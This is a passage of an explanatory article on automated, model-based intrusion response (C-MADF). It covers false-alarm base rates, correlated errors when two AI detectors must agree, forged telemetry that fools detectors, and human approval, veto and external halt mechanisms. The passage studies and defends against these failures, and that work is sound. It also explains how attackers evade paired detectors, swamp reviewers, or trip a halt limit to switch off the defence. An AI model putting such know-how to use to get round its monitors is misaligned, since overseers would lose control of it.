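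The precision of 99.7 percent is misleading because, with these error rates, it is only possible if about 85 percent of the test cases were attacks. At Axelsson's site, where 20 records in a million are malicious, a false positive rate of 1.8 percent would produce about 18,000 false alarms a day. Only about 0.1 percent of all alarms would be real, well below the break-even share of 0.99 percent.

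It would make more sense to run C-MADF only on alarms that another detector has already raised. If the two systems' errors were independent, C-MADF would reduce Axelsson's 1,000 false alarms to about 18 and keep 13 or 14 of the 14 true ones, so more than 40 percent of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice the result would probably be worse, because harmless events that trigger one detector tend to trigger others.

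Requiring evidence should stop crude manipulation, such as a forged log entry reporting heavy traffic when no program on the machine was sending any. It is less clear whether C-MADF could cope with an attacker who forges both the log entry and the evidence of a program sending traffic. The paper proves that an extra check of this kind can't increase the number of wrong actions for a given stream of events, which is true of any rule that only cancels actions. It also proves that manipulation can't raise the false positive rate by more than the amount by which it changes the overall distribution of harmless telemetry. This bound allows many false alarms if an attacker can change that distribution a lot. The paper acknowledges that it offers no worst-case guarantee, and it reports no separate results for manipulated telemetry.

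The C-MADF evaluation also didn't measure the delay before a response. The two policies are small neural networks, so choosing a step should take very little time. Collecting the evidence takes longer, and a case that goes to a person takes as long as that person needs. C-MADF also relies on investigation stages that people wrote in advance, so it may be slow or unable to respond properly to an attack that doesn't fit them.

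### Two models that make the same mistakes

The owner can also require two detectors to agree before the software acts. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* analyses the question for programs that write code and programs that check it, using a formula that also applies to a pair of detectors:

chance that both are wrong = (chance that one is wrong × chance that the other is wrong) + covariance.

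The covariance is positive when both detectors tend to go wrong on the same events. Suppose 10 percent of a company's harmless events are unusual, such as an administrator working at night. Each detector wrongly flags 41 percent of the unusual events and 1 percent of the others, which makes 5 percent overall. If their errors were unrelated, both would flag the same harmless event only 0.25 percent of the time. Because both are wrong more often on the unusual events, the real figure is about 1.7 percent, almost seven times as high.

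Models from different companies may be similar, because their developers often train them on the same public data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a 2026 experiment in which coding agents produced 48 versions of the same program. Taking the majority answer of three versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study, with 12 models and 224 programming problems, a majority vote among five programs achieved less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. A third study found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

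Mixing models therefore helps, but less than one might hope. All of this evidence comes from tasks other than intrusion detection, and neither study of generated programs has been peer reviewed yet. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring how often a particular pair fails together, separately for each type of error, and repeating the measurement whenever either model changes. It describes pairing a learned model with a check that isn't learned as a better option, since a fixed rule is unlikely to share the model's blind spots.

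Requiring two detectors to agree before the system takes disruptive action makes it harder for an attacker to trigger that action falsely, because the attacker has to fool both. It also makes evasion easier, because fooling either one prevents the response. If each detector independently catches 70 percent of attacks, both catch only 49 percent. Alerting an analyst when either detector fires, and taking disruptive action only when both do, can reduce this problem. The detectors can run at the same time, so the system waits only for the slower one, but the company pays for both.

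### A person who can stop it

Requiring a person to approve every action would stop any manipulation that the person recognises, but few companies could staff this at the alarm rates in Axelsson's example. Reviewing 1,000 alarms a day at three minutes each takes 50 hours, and an attacker who induces another 1,000 adds 50 more. People under that pressure are likely to start approving whatever the software suggests, in which case the attacker still gets the wrong action, but after a delay.

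With a veto, the software acts first and a person can reverse the action, so the response isn't delayed. A veto can't prevent the initial disruption, but it limits how long a wrong action lasts if somebody is watching and can undo it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that when there are many actions, checking a sample afterwards will catch more mistakes than approving them one by one. It presents this as a hypothesis to be tested, but the prediction fits older research on how people supervise machines that are usually right.

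The same paper suggests ways to keep reviewers alert. Reviewers should write down their own judgement before they see the software's, and managers should occasionally insert a known mistake to see whether reviewers catch it. If a reviewer never overrules software that is known to make errors, the review probably isn't working. The C-MADF paper proposes limiting how many cases each analyst receives in a given period, with the most dangerous sent immediately and the rest held for batches. This keeps the queue manageable but gives an attacker a reason to make a real intrusion look minor.

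*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also argues that the power to halt the defence must lie outside the models, because an attacker who has corrupted them may also have corrupted their checks on each other. A simple program could do this, for example by suspending automatic isolation once the defence has isolated 50 machines in five minutes. The limit would have to be chosen carefully, since an attacker who caused 50 false alarms could use it to switch off the defence. A safer design would suspend only the most disruptive actions and leave short, narrow blocks running while someone investigates.
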